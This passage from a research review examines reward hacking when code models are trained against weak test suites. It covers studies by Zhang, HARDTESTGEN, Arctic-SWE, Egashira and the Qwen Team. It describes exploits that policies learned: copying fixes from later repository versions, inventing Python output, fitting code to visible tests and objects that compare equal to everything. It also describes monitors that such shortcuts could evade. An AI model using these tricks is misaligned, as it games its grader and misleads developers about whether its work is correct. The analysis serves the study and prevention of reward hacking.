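Before training, Zhang had the original model write 16 programs for each problem and checked how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted well which problems would later reward the policy for programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for problem difficulty. On the 77 problems where the audit found a gap, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of these failures came from 18 problems, so a developer could remove many of them by repairing a few test suites.

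A correct program can fail an extra test. Zhang wrote rules for judging such failures and applied them to all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. By these rules, 47.57% of the programs were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In most other cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, expected an unstated convention or ran out of time. The experiment therefore compared a suite that accepted too much with one that sometimes rejected correct programs.

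Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the audit | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Truly wrong, among rewarded programs that failed extra tests | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |

The Llama figure in the last row is the least certain because Zhang checked those programs less thoroughly. The overall gap on new problems stayed within the 1.5-point margin for all three models, although Llama's results on MBPP alone were too variable to rule out a larger gap there.

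One result for Qwen did not hold for DeepSeek. After training on weak tests, Qwen did 1.6 points worse on new problems whose original tests were weak, but DeepSeek did 1.4 points better.

### Errors the models already made

Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them new ones. If the Qwen policy had been learning to exploit the tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests should have grown, but it rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

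The untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 of the most persistent errors and sampled new programs from the three untrained models, keeping those that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. For nine of the 11, the typical wrong answer was at least as common among these programs as after training. The errors also stayed varied. On the problem with the most persistent error, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, whereas a policy that had learned one trick would probably have repeated it.

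The policy did have opportunities to learn such tricks. In about 12% of the groups where at least one attempt passed the original tests, every passing attempt failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only incorrect programs. In groups where both correct and incorrect programs passed, both received the same score, so the reward did not favor the incorrect ones.

Zhang also trained DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three new runs for each suite, and again found no rise. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a fairly small rise, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

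All of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. A larger model might find exploits that these models never tried, and repair tasks offer more places to look for them because they involve many files and commands.

### Two experiments in which better tests helped

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 programming-contest problems. They compared the tests in TACO, an existing collection, with their own. For some of their tests, GPT-4o describes flawed solutions to a problem, works out when they would fail, and writes code that generates inputs meant to trigger those failures. This resembles mutation testing, except that GPT-4o only has to describe the flawed programs, not write them. The expected outputs come from correct solutions that people wrote for the contests.

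They then tested the models on 105 new problems:

| Tests used as the reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| New tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

Training on the TACO tests slightly lowered the score for single attempts, while training on the new tests raised the scores for both one and ten attempts. But the 2.5-point advantage on single attempts amounts to fewer than three problems, and the 7.6-point advantage over ten attempts to eight. The table gives one result per suite, each from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

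The new tests also differed from TACO's in their rate of false rejection, not just false acceptance. When He and colleagues checked both sets on programs by another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TACO's tests accepted 79% of the correct programs on average and the new ones accepted 92%. Some of the benefit in training could therefore have come from fewer false rejections.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with repair tasks. The experiment began with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the original bug and passed on the reference patch. A model judge found that the tests for 5,351 of these tasks (30%) would still give full reward to a wrong patch. One task, from the image library Pillow, involved a function that should invert black-and-white images. The test called the function but never checked the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

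Qwen3.8-27B then strengthened the tests for these tasks. It had access to the reference patch, but could add only checks that followed from the issue or the project's established behaviour. This produced 4,889 tasks with both a usable original suite and a usable stronger one. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B once on the original suites and once on the stronger ones.

After 200 steps, the model trained on the stronger suites solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the evaluation. The other model never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. These scores come from the benchmark's own tests, so the advantage wasn't limited to the new tests. But the benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches, so the gap in correct fixes could be larger or smaller.

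Part of the gain may arise because the training software permanently drops a task once all eight attempts in a group pass. By step 250, it had dropped 40.9% of tasks with the original suites and 29.0% with the stronger ones. A weak test can therefore end practice on a task that the policy hasn't learned to solve. This harm is separate from reinforcing wrong programs, and a developer could reduce it by rechecking dropped tasks later.

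The stronger suites had to accept the reference patch and reject the unrepaired code, but they didn't have to reject any particular wrong patch. Liu and colleagues added that check later and tried it on only 20 tasks. As with MBPP+, the result supports stronger tests in general but provides little evidence about mutants. Most of their comparisons also use only one run of each version.

Several differences could explain why Liu and colleagues found a difference of several points and Zhang found almost none. Their model, Qwen3.5-4B, had much more to gain, since it began at 47.4% and improved by about 12 points with the stronger suites. They also trained only on tasks whose suites the judge had found weak, whereas the audit found gaps in fewer than a third of Zhang's suites. Zhang's measurement is better, with five runs per suite, but it was made at a scale where weak tests had less chance to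 affect the result.

### Why repeatable errors can do more damage

Training can tolerate many errors in the reward if they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while corrupting the rewards at random. At noise rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of a run without added noise, and at 30% it stayed within about two. They caution that their uncertainty ranges allow for larger losses and that these figures don't establish a general limit.

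This agrees with the theory that random errors mostly slow learning as long as Gupta and Joshi's measure, $J$, is above zero. But in the *Rate or Fate?* (2026) experiments, false acceptances often did more damage than false rejections at the same $J$.

Egashira and colleagues showed that the result can be very different when a checker's errors repeat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with long decimals, which a program can always check, and then altered the checker in known ways. In one version, it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to start with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write Python-like code and invent its output.

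The two words led to different habits, and the habits affected accuracy differently. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a phrase $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the phrase, and $A^*(y)$ is the score an error-free checker would give attempt $y$. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, so right attempts score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Then $C(t)$ is about +0.58 if the phrase appears in one right attempt and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong attempts.

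Common phrases with a negative value tended to make training collapse, while common phrases with a positive value made it level off. Rare phrases with a negative value usually disappeared before they could do harm. The initial rate of false acceptance was a poor predictor of the damage. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both, although it let through fewer wrong answers at first.

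False rejections were less harmful here because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving. A policy can't learn to avoid a rejection if the test requires a detail it can't guess.

The errors in Zhang's experiment also repeated but did little harm, likely in part because each earned reward on only one problem. A wrong version of `late_fee` might pass the `late_fee` tests, but it earns nothing on other problems. The word "python", however, earned reward on every sum, so every group of attempts could reinforce the same habit.

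Liu and colleagues saw a trick of the second kind in a run where the agent's copy of each project still included later versions that contained the fix. The agent ran commands that looked beyond the current version in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. A policy can evidently learn an exploit quickly when it increases the reward on many tasks.

Each test written from a mutant covers the logic of one task, but the exploits that training can reinforce fastest, such as copying the fix or returning an object that compares equal to everything, work on many tasks. Tests written from mutants could close every gap of the kind Zhang studied and still fail to stop these exploits.

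### Whether any fixed reward can be enough

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues more broadly that no fixed reward will keep working as policies become more capable. A test suite only approximates what the user wants, and users often notice a missing requirement only when they see a program that breaks it. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever gaps remain in the tests, so developers must keep improving the grader along with the model.

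In their main experiment on software repair, they kept the tests but added a monitor that examined the commands and files in each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as searching online for the original fix. At intervals during training, a reviewing model checked recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

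| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The policy trained without the monitor scored higher on the tests. But late in training, its passes without flagged shortcuts fell sharply, even though its ordinary pass rate stayed high.

These figures count only the shortcuts that the monitor recognised, which were the ones that training had penalised. A policy that switched to an unknown shortcut would appear to have stopped using them. The experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show that the updates were necessary. A good fixed monitor might have done as well.

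The results are more informative about access to answers than about hardened tests, which can't catch a copied fix. In an earlier analysis of attempts on training tasks, the Qwen Team found that about 60% passed overall. Agents retrieved all or part of a solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those passed. They fitted code to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and 51.62% of those passed.

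Zhang's results don't contradict the broader claim, because those policies improved very little. Rajan's finding that a newer attacker beat the same tests on many more tasks fits the claim better. Still, the claim is too strong if it covers every task. A grader could run `late_fee` in a separate process and check the answer for every whole number of days from −1,000 to 1,000. Any program that passed would be right for all those inputs, however capable its author. The argument is much stronger for repair tasks, because few of them have requirements that a developer can state and check so completely.

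### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether tests written from mutants make a better reward than tests written in other ways. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded a policy for killing mutants with its own tests, but the benchmark's hidden tests still judged its patches. A direct comparison would train the same policy on the same tasks with four different suites:

- the original tests
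- the original tests plus tests that kill surviving mutants
- the original tests plus tests that block successful attacks
- the original tests plus an equal number of tests that the same model wrote without seeing mutants or attacks

The developer needs the last suite because a capable model can find many gaps just by writing more tests, as the first stage of SWE-ABS showed. The developer should also run all four suites on a varied set of correct patches, to avoid mistaking a difference in false rejections for a difference in strength.

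After training, independent tests should check the policies' programs on both the training tasks and new ones. People, or a model that had no part in the hardening, could write these tests. The training tasks would show how often each policy earned reward for incorrect programs, and the new tasks would show whether this had made it worse at coding. New attackers, some with access to the tests and some without, should then try to get incorrect programs past each suite. Attack rates overstate the danger in training if the attackers find gaps that the trained policies never used, and understate it if the policies found gaps that the attackers missed.

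The experiment would need models of several sizes and enough repeated runs to detect a small effect. With five runs per suite, Zhang's results had an uncertainty of ±0.58 to ±0.80 points. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take about 20 runs per suite, or 80 for all four. That is feasible for a small model writing short functions but would be expensive for repair agents, since each of Liu and colleagues' training runs used eight B200 GPUs. However, a gap as large as the one they found would take far fewer runs to confirm.
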